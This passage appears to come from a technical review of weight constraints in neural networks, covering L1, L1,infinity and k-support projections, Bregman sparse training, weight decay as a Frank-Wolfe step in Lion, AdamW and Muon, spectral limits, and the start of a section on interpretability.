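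An alternative that needs less computation first projects the list of column sizes onto an L1 ball, then projects each column separately to its new size. Perez and Barlaud (2024) call this a bi-level projection in *Multi-level projection with exponential parallel speedup*. They point out that the result satisfies the limit but isn't the nearest point that does.

The table applies these rules to an invented layer with three inputs and two units. Each cell gives the weights from one input to the two units.

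| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 1.4, 0.4 | – |
| L1 projection, radius 5 | 2.9, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3, 0 | 2.45 |
| Two-stage L1, radius 5 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2.47 |
| L1,infinity projection, radius 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2.85 |
| Two-stage L1,infinity, radius 3 | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 2.98 |

The L1 projection and the L1,infinity projection each remove two weights. The L1 projection removes them from different columns, leaving all three inputs in use, while the L1,infinity projection removes input 3.

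The two L1 rows use the same region, because the L1 norms of the columns add up to the L1 norm of the whole matrix. But only the two-stage rule removes an input, so in this case the zeros gather in one column because of the update rule, not the limit.

The two L1,infinity rules can also remove different inputs, because whether a column is removed depends on its sum under the exact projection and on its largest entry under the two-stage rule. An input with 100 weights of 0.1 has a column sum of 10 but a largest entry of 0.1, so the two-stage rule is more likely to remove it.

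For a matrix with n rows and m columns, the usual algorithms for the exact L1,infinity projection take time proportional to nm log(nm). Barlaud's method takes time proportional to nm + J log(nm), where J is roughly the number of entries that the projection leaves unchanged and is close to zero when most columns become zero. The two-stage rule takes time proportional to nm, or to n + m with unlimited parallel processors.

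### Plain L1 balls in deep networks

Besides their MNIST tests, Grigas and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. In the two layers trained with L1 limits and Frank-Wolfe steps, the average share of a unit's incoming weights that ended above their threshold of 0.001 was 15.1% in one layer and 13.3% in the other. The rest counted as removed but were not necessarily zero. The network's test accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 57.8% for a network trained with SGD. When they kept only the largest 5% of weights in both layers, accuracy fell to 49.5% in the constrained network and 23.6% in the SGD network.

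Barlaud and Guyard compared the exact and two-stage L1 rules in *Learning sparse deep neural networks using efficient structured projections on convex constraints* (2020). They used a fully connected network with four hidden layers on MNIST and measured computation in multiply-add operations.

| Training | Radius | Memory (kB) | Operations (thousands) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | – | 3,989 | 2,379 | 98.3% |
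| L1 projection | 200 | 438 | 1,960 | 98.29% |
| Two-stage L1 | 400 | 215 | 480 | 98.07% |
| Two-stage L1 | 200 | 72 | 150 | 97.7% |

The memory figures are estimates based on how far the weights could be compressed, not counts of zeros. The L1 projection cut memory by 89% but operations by only 18%. At the same radius, the two-stage rule cut operations by 94% and lost about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. It also used much less memory than the L1 projection, which suggests that it produced more zeros, so the arrangement of the zeros may not explain the whole reduction in operations. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the two-stage rule cut operations by only about 30%, and the L1 projection barely reduced them.

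The procedure behind these results uses the region only briefly:

1. Train the network with Adam, without a limit.
2. Project the weights once and record which ones are exactly zero.
3. Return the remaining weights to their starting values.
4. Train again with the zero weights frozen.

Projection onto the L1 ball determines which weights to delete, but the second round of training has no projection, so the surviving weights can grow beyond the ball's radius. These experiments therefore test L1 projection as a method of pruning, which means removing weights from a trained network. They cannot show the effect of keeping an L1 limit throughout training.

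### Finding a few useful inputs among thousands

In some biological data, each sample has thousands of measurements but fewer than 2% of them are relevant. Barlaud's 2023 paper uses the L1,infinity ball to find the relevant ones. The network is a supervised autoencoder, which compresses each sample to one number per class, then uses those numbers to classify the sample and approximately reconstruct the original measurements.

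The main test used 1,000 artificial samples with 10,000 inputs each, of which 64 were informative. The network's first hidden layer had 100 units, so its weight matrix had a million entries. Training followed the project, rewind and retrain procedure described above. The results were:

| Projection | Radius | Columns exactly zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 86.6% ± 2.0 |
| L1 | 10 | 81.94% | 89.1% ± 1.8 |
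| L1,infinity | 0.1 | 99.6% | 92.77% ± 1.8 |

A column counts as removed only if all its weights are exactly zero. The L1 projection also removed most columns, because a tight enough L1 limit leaves too few nonzero weights to cover every input. The L1,infinity network kept about 40 inputs and at most 4,000 of the million first-layer weights. It was the most accurate network even though it must have discarded at least 24 of the 64 informative inputs.

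The radius of 0.1 also gave the highest accuracy of the several radii compared, so selecting it may have slightly inflated the result. The gain also depends on retraining with fewer inputs. A control that kept the 40 largest columns and retrained in the same way would show whether the L1,infinity ball is better than simple ranking.

In *A new Linear Time Bi-level ℓ1,∞ projection*, Barlaud, Perez and Marmorat (2024) tested both L1,infinity rules on real data covering 779 cells and 10,000 genes. The data come from an experiment that silenced chosen genes and looked for changes in the activity of others. *Detecting subtle transcriptomic perturbations induced by lncRNAs knock-down in single-cell CRISPRi screening* describes how a sparse autoencoder can select both the genes that respond and the treated cells that changed.

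Accuracy on these data was 84.6% without projection, 92.68% with the exact projection and 93.88% with the two-stage rule. Both projections clearly improved accuracy, but the 1.2-point gap between them is smaller than the reported variation of about 1.8 points in each. As before, the projection determined which columns to set to exactly zero before retraining.

### The k-support norm and later pruning

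An L1 ball limits the sum of the weights' absolute values, so projecting onto it can shrink weights even when only a few are nonzero. For example, the vector (0.8, 0.6) has an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 1.4, so projecting it onto an L1 ball of radius 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.4). The k-support norm avoids this shrinkage for vectors with up to k nonzero entries. Its ball of radius τ is the smallest convex set containing every vector that has at most k nonzero entries and an L2 norm of at most τ. With k = 2 and τ = 1, (0.8, 0.6) is already in the ball, so projection leaves it unchanged.

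With k = 1 the region is an L1 ball, and with k equal to the number of weights it is an L2 ball. The linear minimisation oracle keeps the k largest entries of the gradient, sets the others to zero, reverses the signs and scales the result to length τ. For the gradient (4, 3, 1), with k = 2 and τ = 10, it returns (−8, −6, 0). The K-sparse polytope's oracle would give both selected weights the same size. Apart from the scaling, most of the computation goes into finding the k largest entries, which takes expected time proportional to the number of weights.

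*Compression-aware Training of Neural Networks using Frank-Wolfe* applies this norm to whole convolutional filters. In each layer, the oracle selects the k filters with the largest gradients and moves their weights in proportion to those gradients. The other filters shrink.

The aim was a network that could lose many filters after training without being retrained. One test used ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. After training, the researchers deleted the same share of filters from every layer, choosing those with the smallest L1 norms. They then recalculated the averages that the network uses to normalise its signals, but did not retrain the weights. The table gives test accuracy after pruning, averaged over two runs.

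| Filters removed | SGD with weight decay | k-support ball with Frank-Wolfe | Auto-balanced pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60.32% | 90.72% | 91.45% |
| 70% | 32.83% | 90.39% | 91.43% |
| 80% | 14.49% | 87.51% | 91.17% |
| 90% | 10.92% | 35.15% | 28.91% |

The percentages in the first column describe the pruning step, not the trained weights, because Frank-Wolfe had made the unselected filters small but generally not exactly zero. Before pruning, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 95.0% accuracy. The k-support network was somewhat less accurate, but removing filters affected it far less.

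Auto-balanced pruning, a 2018 method, penalises some filters and encourages others to grow, without using a norm ball. It did better than the k-support ball until 90% of the filters were gone. The two methods were nearly level with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. After 40% of filters were removed, accuracy was 58.95% with the k-support ball, 59.27% with auto-balanced pruning and 0.65% with ordinary SGD.

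Robustness to pruning depended on the step-size rule as well as the region. The researchers compared the two step-size rules from the 2020 paper, using a k-support limit on individual weights. Scaling steps by the gradient's length gave higher accuracy than scaling them by the region's diameter, both before and after pruning. They attribute this to feedback in networks that normalise their signals, where smaller weights produce larger gradients, which lead to longer steps and shrink the unselected weights faster.

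The advantage also disappeared with retraining. Networks trained with SGD matched or beat those trained with Frank-Wolfe, even when both received the same amount of retraining.

### Why a radius does not fix the number of weights

A vector with a single weight of 10 and a vector with 1,000 weights of 0.01 both lie on the boundary of an L1 ball of radius 10. The number of weights that remain nonzero therefore depends on the network and its data as well as the radius.

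Doubling all the weights and the radius leaves the same weights at zero after projection. A radius therefore means little unless we know how large the weights would be without the constraint, which varies with the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training.

In experiments by Barlaud and colleagues, the best radius varied with the data set and the method. For the exact L1,infinity projection, it was 1 and 0.5 on two artificial data sets and 0.1 on the gene data. For the two-stage rule, it was 2, 1 and 0.25 on the same data sets. Someone who wanted exactly 95% of the weights to be zero would have to try several radii and count the zeros each time.

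An L0 limit caps the number of nonzero weights. Hard thresholding after every training step enforces the limit, but it can fix which weights stay nonzero before training has shown which ones are useful. Gradual pruning raises the share of zeros in stages. To reach 90% zeros over ten epochs (passes through the data), one schedule keeps about 79% of the remaining nonzero weights at each epoch (0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.1).

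Aloradi, Roith and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Regularization for Sparsity Control in Bregman-Based Optimizers*, trained a speaker-recognition network with 90% of its weights at zero and found that timing can make a very large difference. Pruning once at the start gave a validation accuracy of 7.5%, while a gradual schedule gave 96.8%. Both had the same final limit on the number of nonzero weights, so the difference came from when and how those weights were selected.

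### Adjusting the pressure during training

Bregman-based optimisers bring weights into use gradually. For each weight w, they store a running total p of past gradient steps. An update has two parts:

1. p ← p − η∇L(w), as in an ordinary gradient step.
2. w = sign(p) · max(|p| − λ, 0), which is soft-thresholding with threshold λ.

Suppose p starts at zero, λ is 1 and a steady gradient raises p by 0.05 per step. The weight stays at exactly zero for 20 steps and then grows by 0.05 per step. With a gradient one tenth as strong, it would stay at zero for 200 steps. If the gradients keep changing sign and cancel out, the weight may never leave zero.

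The threshold delays when a weight becomes nonzero but doesn't limit how large it can grow. The zeros come from the update rule, since there is no norm ball constraining the weights. These zeros are exact, so the network needs no later pruning.

With a fixed λ, more totals cross the threshold as training continues, so the share of zeros falls and may match the target for only a few epochs. The right λ also depends on the optimiser. To reach roughly 75% zeros in one network, Aloradi and colleagues needed a λ of 0.025 with LinBreg, which uses plain gradient steps, and 10 with AdaBreg, which uses Adam-style steps. They attribute this 400-fold difference to the larger weights that Adam-style steps produce.

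The method adjusts λ during training. Every 50 steps, it compares the current share of zeros with the target. If there are too few zeros, it multiplies λ by 1 + α × gap, where the gap is the difference between the two shares. If there are too many, it divides λ by the same factor. With α = 1, a target of 90% and a current share of 85%, λ rises by 5%. The method adjusts λ less often once the network is close to the target.

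Aloradi and colleagues tested this on speaker verification, which means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. They used two networks, ECAPA-TDNN with 14.7 million parameters and ResNet34 with 6.6 million, plus a classifier layer used only in training. They counted weights as removed only if they were exactly zero, and left biases and normalisation layers out of the sparse training. The method generally reached its sparsity targets of 75% to 99%, although the sparsity of ResNet34 with AdaBreg kept oscillating around a 95% target on one data set. With up to 95% of their weights at zero, the best sparse networks were as accurate as dense ones, and so were networks trained with gradual pruning.

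At 99% sparsity, the main problem was where the remaining weights were. The table gives the equal error rate on one VoxCeleb test set. This is the error rate when the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, and guessing gives 50%.

| Network and optimiser | Same λ in all layers | λ doubled in the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, LinBreg | 6.13% | 5.56% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, AdaBreg | 7.25% | 6.05% |
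| ResNet34, LinBreg | 7.13% | 5.94% |
| ResNet34, AdaBreg | 49.43% | 7.97% |

A sparsity target fixes the total number of nonzero weights, but the update rule determines how they are distributed between layers. Both optimisers kept the classifier layer much denser than the rest. In ResNet34 this layer had 1.8 million of about 8.4 million weights. A 99% target leaves about 84,000 nonzero weights in total, so a classifier that kept 4% of its weights would account for 72,000 of them, and the other layers would be almost empty. The classifier is discarded after training. Doubling λ in that layer shifted the remaining weights to the layers that are kept.

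Keeping weights at exactly zero during training can also reduce the computation needed. Lunk, Scott and Bungert (2026), in *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent*, alternate between periods when any weight can become nonzero and periods when the pattern of zeros is frozen. By their theoretical count, standard Bregman training needs 38% of the operations of SGD, and their version needs 6% with the same test accuracy. The measured saving was smaller, about half the training time on a processor running code that exploits the zeros.

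Neither the speaker-verification study nor the earlier experiments compared Bregman training, L1,infinity balls and k-support balls on the same network. The methods also produce different kinds of sparsity, so a fair test would need to hold constant the share of exact zeros, the amount of retraining and whether the zeros must fill whole columns.

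## Limits built into the optimisers of large language models

Large language models are networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their designers rarely choose a feasible region for the weights, but they usually apply weight decay. With several popular optimisers, weight decay confines the weights to a norm ball, and each training step is a Frank-Wolfe step. Such a step moves the weights part of the way towards the point chosen by the oracle. The strength of the decay sets the ball's radius, so we can check whether trained weights come near the limit.

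### How weight decay creates a norm ball

Normalised steepest descent is steepest descent in a chosen norm, with steps of a fixed size. Let g be the gradient and s the vector of norm 1 with the largest g · s. With learning rate η and weight decay of strength d, the new weights are

(1 − ηd)w − ηs

= (1 − ηd)w + ηd(−s/d)

= (1 − γ)w + γv, where γ = ηd and v = −s/d.

The last line is a Frank-Wolfe step. Among all vectors of norm at most 1/d, −s/d has the smallest inner product with the gradient, so v is the point the oracle returns for a ball of radius 1/d.

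In the earlier two-weight example, with d = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the radius is 2 and the step size γ is 0.1. In the L-infinity norm, s contains the sign of each gradient. Both gradients are negative at (0.5, 0.5), so the step multiplies each weight by 0.9 and adds 0.2. The result is (0.65, 0.65), which matches the Frank-Wolfe step in the L-infinity ball of radius 2.

*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves this identity for every norm under two conditions: the weights are already in the ball, and the learning rate is below 1/d. If the weights start outside, their excess over the radius shrinks exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. Both conditions are easy to meet. With a decay of 0.1, the radius is 10 and the learning rate only has to be below 10.

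Each step adds at most η to the norm of the weights, and decay removes ηd times that norm. The radius is therefore 1/d, the norm at which decay cancels the largest possible growth. Ordinary SGD with weight decay does not confine the weights to a fixed ball, because its steps grow with the gradient.

The choice of norm determines the optimiser. Bolatov, Riabinin and colleagues (2026), in *LionMuon*, list these cases:

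| Norm | Direction of the step | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | The gradient divided by its length | Normalised SGD |
| L-infinity | The sign of each weight's gradient | Sign gradient descent, Lion |
| Spectral | The gradient matrix with its nonzero singular values set to 1 | Muon |

### Lion and AdamW

Lion, an optimiser discovered through an automated search over programs, averages past and current gradients and uses only the sign of each entry in the average. Sfyraki and Wang (2025), in *Lions and Muons*, prove that Lion is a stochastic Frank-Wolfe method in an L-infinity ball of radius 1/d. Their version of Frank-Wolfe passes the same average to its oracle, so the two methods produce identical weights at every step, even with noisy gradients.

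AdamW is Adam with decoupled weight decay. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. For a steady gradient the ratio is 1 or −1, as in Lion. But the two averages respond at different speeds, so after a sudden change in the gradient the ratio can exceed 1 in magnitude, and the step can be too long for the identity to hold.

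Xie and Li's theorem for AdamW therefore concerns only where training ends. It assumes that every gradient uses the full training set, that the learning rate never rises and that the learning rates add up to infinity. It also assumes that the average of squared gradients has at least as long a memory as the average of gradients. If the weights converge, they satisfy the gradient test for a minimum of the loss in the L-infinity ball of radius 1/d. If the loss is also convex, they minimise it within that ball. The theorem does not guarantee convergence, and Xie and Li give an example in which the memory condition fails and the weights end outside the ball.

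Under the gradient test for an L-infinity ball, a weight can have a nonzero gradient only if it is at its limit. Any other weight must have a gradient of zero, as it would without the limit.

Xie and Li tested the theorem on a two-layer transformer, the type of network that most language models use. When the settings met the theorem's conditions, AdamW kept the largest weight within about 1 at a decay strength of 1, and within about 0.5 at a strength of 2. With Adam without decoupled decay, the largest weight kept growing. With AdamW's default memory settings, the weights exceeded both limits. The largest weight still approached the limit when each gradient used half of the training set, but such gradients are far less noisy than those from the small batches used in ordinary training.

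### Muon and singular values

Muon, introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. Developers have used it or its variants to train large language models including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4.

Suppose the gradient is a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Muon keeps these directions but sets both singular values to 1. The result is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

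| Step | Rows of the matrix | Stretch along (1, 1) | Stretch along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Lion | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Lion gives every weight a step of the same size, which in this example removes the weaker direction. Muon's step is the same size in both directions. For a diagonal gradient with entries 3 and 1, Lion and Muon would take the same step. Rotating the inputs and outputs only rotates Muon's step, but it changes Lion's in other ways too.

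Any gradient matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. Muon steps along −UVᵀ. The spectral norm limits each singular value separately, so the oracle for a spectral-norm ball of radius 1/d sets every singular value to 1/d and returns −UVᵀ/d, just as the L-infinity oracle takes every weight to its limit. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a short series of matrix multiplications, because calculating the singular values at every step would be slow.

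Sfyraki and Wang prove that Muon with weight decay is a Frank-Wolfe method in this ball. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, arrive at the same constrained problem in a different way. Under some technical conditions, they prove that the weights converge to points satisfying the gradient test if the learning rates stay below 1/d and have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum. Their objective equals the ordinary loss inside the ball and is infinite outside it, so unlike an L2 penalty, it adds no penalty for larger weights within the ball.

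Many implementations multiply Muon's step for a matrix with m rows and n columns by 0.2√max(m, n), so that the step's entries are about as large as those of an AdamW step. Unless they scale the decay too, this multiplies the ball's radius by the same factor. With a decay of 0.1, the radius for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix is then 64 instead of 10.

### Whether the limits bind

A decay of 0.1 gives Lion and AdamW a limit of 10 for each weight. In a layer with 1,024 inputs, a weight commonly starts at about 0.03, more than 300 times smaller. An example with invented but realistic settings, 100,000 training steps at a learning rate of 0.00015, shows how hard it is to reach the limit. A weight that starts near zero and moves in the same direction at every step reaches 10 × (1 − e^−1.5), or about 7.8. If the direction is random at each step, the weight's typical size settles at about √(η/(2d)), where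 η is the learning rate and d is the decay, which gives 0.027.

Noise lowers AdamW's weights further. If a gradient's random variation is ten times its average, AdamW's average step is only about a tenth of what a steady gradient would produce, so it balances the decay at a weight of about 1 instead of 10. Xie and Li also think weights are unlikely to reach the limit when gradients are very noisy. Weights did reach the limit in their own runs, but those runs used a decay of 1 to 2, so they do not show that weights would reach it with a weaker decay such as 0.1.

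Measurements of Muon's weights also suggest that they mostly stay below the limit. The limit does not depend on the learning rate, so weights held at it would keep their size when the learning rate fell. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that, in networks 1,024 units wide, the root-mean-square weight fell by roughly 60% from its peak under constant decay. This fits the balance between random steps and shrinkage, which gives smaller weights at lower learning rates. When the decay fell with the square of the learning rate, the weights kept a nearly constant size, which also fits this balance. A few singular values could still be at the limit without showing in an average over all weights.

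Training also tends to start well inside the ball. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) uses weight decay of at most 0.2, which gives a radius of at least 5, and puts the initial spectral norm of a square matrix at about √2. Standard random-matrix theory gives 2√2 for the same initialisation, which is still below 5.

Muon's steps alone do not keep the spectral norms of weight matrices small. *Musec* (2026) measured spectral norms of 300 to 400 in a medium-sized language model trained with Muon at a very high learning rate of 0.2. Two methods that clip singular values in the optimiser kept the norms below 10. No entry of a matrix can exceed the spectral norm in magnitude, so every weight in the clipped matrices was below 10 in magnitude, and an additional L-infinity limit of 10 would have had no effect.

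*MuonGS* (2026) gives an example in which weights approach the limit because every step points in the same direction and only the decay slows them. The loss is e raised to the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so it always falls as those entries become more negative. With a decay of 0.2, two diagonal entries that start at −4 approach the limit of −5. A language model's gradients rarely point in the same direction so consistently.

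### How decay acts inside the ball

Weight decay may keep pulling the weights away from a point where the gradient is zero, even when that point is well within the limit, inside the ball. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) contrasts this with projected gradient descent, which can settle at such a point.

Decay also affects how much each step changes the network. Many modern networks rescale signals after a layer, so the direction of the layer's weights matters but their length has little effect on the output. A step of a given length turns a short weight vector more than a long one. In the *MuonGS* example, each step changes a diagonal entry by 0.04. Without decay, the entries grow to about 4,000 after 100,000 steps, so a step changes them by 0.001%. With decay, they stay near 5, so a step changes them by 0.8%. Xie and Li cite earlier work that describes this as a change in the effective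 learning rate. Because decay has this additional effect, a benefit from weight decay is poor evidence that the norm ball itself helps.

Bolatov and colleagues' optimiser alternates one Muon step with one or more Lion steps. Lion's sign matrix can have a much larger spectral norm than Muon's, so the Lion steps can take the weights out of Muon's spectral-norm ball. The alternating method still reached a lower loss than Muon, Lion or AdamW on the same number of tokens, in models with 124 million and 355 million parameters, so staying in that ball was evidently not necessary for good training.

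### Training under enforced spectral limits

Researchers can enforce a spectral limit by correcting each matrix after every step. If a matrix has singular values of 20 and 4 and the limit is 10, spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by 2, leaving singular values of 10 and 2. Spectral capping lowers only the value above the limit, leaving 10 and 4, and so produces the permitted matrix nearest to the original.

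In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) used fast approximations of these corrections to train transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. They rescaled the spectral norm to allow for a matrix's shape, which leaves it unchanged for square matrices. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Limit | Correction | Training tokens | Accuracy |
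|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normalisation | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | Normalisation | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
| 8 | Approximate capping | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | Normalisation | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None, standard network | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| None, modified network | None | 0.7 billion | Training diverged |

A limit of 1 clearly restricts what the network can learn, while a limit of 8 restricts it much less. The network with a limit of 16 matched the standard one but needed four times as many tokens. The constrained networks differed from the standard network in more than the limit, because they lacked the layers that normally rescale signals. Without those layers, training worked only with a limit. These results make it plausible that a radius of 64, from the scaled version of Muon, has little direct effect.

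Newhouse and colleagues bounded each network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a change in the input can be multiplied in the output. Limits on the individual matrices combine across layers, so the bound grows quickly with depth. It was 10 for the network with a limit of 1 but 10²⁶⁴ for the network with a limit of 16, which is too large to be useful in practice. Signals inside the second network were still small. Their largest value on one batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard network.

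Across 2,400 small networks trained on images or Shakespeare, Muon achieved lower losses with smaller Lipschitz bounds than AdamW did, under both weight decay and spectral normalisation. In a separate test on deliberately altered images, a network trained with Muon and capping kept its accuracy better than one trained with AdamW and weight decay. Both classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly, but the Lipschitz bound was 15.2 for the Muon network and 7,618.8 for the AdamW network. Because the two networks differed in both optimiser and weight limit, this test doesn't separate the effects of the two.

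Other methods fix the length of the weights instead of capping it. *Muown* (2026) reports that, in a language model with 500 million parameters, the spectral norm of each matrix rose along with the length of its longest row. Freezing every row at its starting length stopped this growth and prevented training from diverging at a learning rate of 0.004. It also gave better results than Muon at lower learning rates. Allowing the lengths to change through a separate update improved the results further, so the fixed lengths were stricter than necessary.

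### DeepSeek's limit on mixing between streams

DeepSeek's constraint applies instead to the residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input so that information can also pass the layer unchanged. Hyper-connections widen this path into several parallel streams and use learned matrices to mix them. As a signal moves through the network, each layer's matrix multiplies it in turn. If each matrix stretches the signal by a factor of 1.1, 60 of them stretch it about 300 times. At a factor of 0.9, less than 0.2% of the signal remains. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes this compounding as the main drawback of unconstrained mixing.

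*mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) restricts each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. Such a matrix has a spectral norm of exactly 1, and the product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so mixing alone cannot amplify the signal, however many layers there are.

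The method trains unrestricted numbers, takes their exponentials and then repeatedly divides the rows and columns by their sums, as *cmHC* (2026) explains. It does not use projected or Frank-Wolfe steps. The repeated division is the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, and after a finite number of rounds the rows and columns sum only approximately to one. The requirement on the sums always restricts the matrix, but the requirement that entries be nonnegative never quite takes effect, because exponentials are always positive and so no entry can reach zero.

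The limit prevents amplification but allows differences between streams to fade. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) describes the learned mixing as close to the identity, which would leave the streams separate. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that the product of the matrices over 30 to 90 layers is almost uniform. Both can be true because small amounts of mixing accumulate across layers. If each layer keeps 95% of each of two streams and takes 5% from the other, the difference between the streams shrinks by a tenth per layer. After 30 layers, about 4% of the difference is left, and the combined matrix has entries of about 0.52 and 0.48.

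### Muon's learned features

Muon's steps are equally large along strong and weak directions in the gradient, so its networks might spread information over more directions. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-S, on ImageNet, and two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, on web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser and kept the amount of training the same. Most results are averages of three runs, but GPT-2 Medium had only one.

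To measure the spread, they used effective rank. Take a matrix with singular values σᵢ and let qᵢ be each squared singular value's share of the total. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ).

The effective rank equals k if k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates. In the two-by-two example, the gradient has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an effective rank of 1.38. The effective rank is 1 for Lion's step and 2 for Muon's.

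Ruan and colleagues applied the formula to the networks' hidden states (a layer's outputs for many inputs) rather than to the weights. They also trained a linear readout on each layer to measure its margin, the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Measure | Adam | SGD | Muon |
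|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 28.49% | 31.85% | 32.17% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 54.12% | 49.22% | 55.84% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on text with typing errors | 39.70 | – | 37.89 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on text with typing errors | 33.64 | – | 31.92 |
| ViT-S, margin at the last layer | 3.13 | 2.74 | 3.29 |
| ViT-S, average effective rank | 1.86 | 3.39 | 6.88 |
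| GPT-2, average effective rank | 11.12 | – | 16.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium, average effective rank | 28.34 | – | 29.67 |

Muon had the best average in every row, but some of the gaps were small. In ResNet-18 it beat SGD by 0.3 percentage points and was slightly worse on two of the four families of image corruption. In GPT-2 Medium its effective rank was only 5% higher than Adam's, compared with 44% higher in GPT-2.

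To test transfer on images, they froze each trained network and fitted a new linear classifier to its last hidden layer. For the language models, they retrained all the weights on sets of instructions, using Adam in every case.

| Network and new task | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, flower species | 82.80% | 84.76% | 85.84% |
| ResNet-18, car models | 49.24% | 52.48% | 52.96% |
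| ViT-S, flower species | 84.57% | 84.69% | 85.99% |
| ViT-S, car models | 44.75% | 40.37% | 46.43% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on Alpaca instructions | 16.25 | – | 15.12 |
| GPT-2, perplexity on WizardLM instructions | 51.91 | – | 45.75 |

Muon also led on the remaining image and instruction tasks, though its advantage on WizardLM was about the same size as the variation between runs (standard deviation 6.85 for Adam and 5.57 for Muon).

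The results do not show that a higher effective rank causes better transfer. ViT-S trained with SGD had a higher effective rank than ViT-S trained with Adam, but was less accurate on corrupted images and on car models. The networks trained with Muon may also have been better at the original task, since the comparison matched the amount of training and not the final loss.

Ruan and colleagues compare optimisers at the same loss in a simplified model, a linear classifier for m groups of n classes. Each class has one input feature shared with the rest of its group and one of its own. The effective rank depends on the ratio of the signal separating groups to the signal separating classes within a group. If the two features have equal strength, this ratio is √(1 + n) with Muon and 1 + n with Adam. For eight groups of eight classes, the ratios are 3 and 9, and their formula gives effective ranks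 of about 37 and 11 out of a possible 63. They also prove that Muon has a larger average margin than Adam at every loss level in this model when m and n are large.

These differences come from the update rule. The simplified model and the GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium runs had no weight decay, so no norm ball limited their weights. ResNet-18 used a weight decay of 0.0001, which gives the ball a radius of 10,000 before any scaling of the steps. For ViT-S, the researchers tuned weight decay separately for each optimiser, so the radius may have differed between optimisers as well as the update rule. The Muon networks used another optimiser for their embeddings, output layers and one-dimensional parameters.

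Two smaller studies also connect Muon's update to a more even spread of singular values. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) compared Muon's solutions with solutions that fit the same data and have the smallest possible sum of singular values. Muon's sums were 1.29 to 2.02 times as large, and its singular values were more even. Muon therefore does not favour solutions with few directions, unlike an L1 limit on the singular values.

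In *Muon as a Residual Connection*, Huang (2026) tested whether this evenness helps later layers. Huang trained the first of two linear layers towards a fixed target with either SGD or Muon, then froze it and trained the second with SGD. The layer trained with Muon ended further from its target than the one trained with SGD, but its singular values were slightly more even. The second layer then needed 13,321 steps instead of 13,436, a saving of under 1%. The saving rose to 12% when both layers trained together.

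Newhouse and colleagues trained networks with Muon at different spectral limits and measured their accuracy and sensitivity, but not the effective rank of their hidden states. Measuring that rank at limits of 1, 8 and 16 would test whether the limit also affects how widely a network spreads information.

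## Whether constrained networks are easier to inspect

A network can be easier to inspect because it has fewer connections to read, because each unit represents one concept, or because an explanation based on its weights correctly predicts what it does on new inputs. A constraint can help with one without helping with the others. Displaying weights as images, as with MNIST, works only for the first layer, so researchers need other tests for deeper networks. Most of the evidence concerns L0 constraints, which limit the number of nonzero weights. In small language models, a strict L0 limit greatly reduces the number of connections that produce a behaviour, but the evidence is mixed on whether it makes units clearer or explanations more reliable at predicting behaviour.

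### Why ordinary weights can mislead

Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons are a poor unit for understanding a network, because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. In the image classifier Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts must share them.

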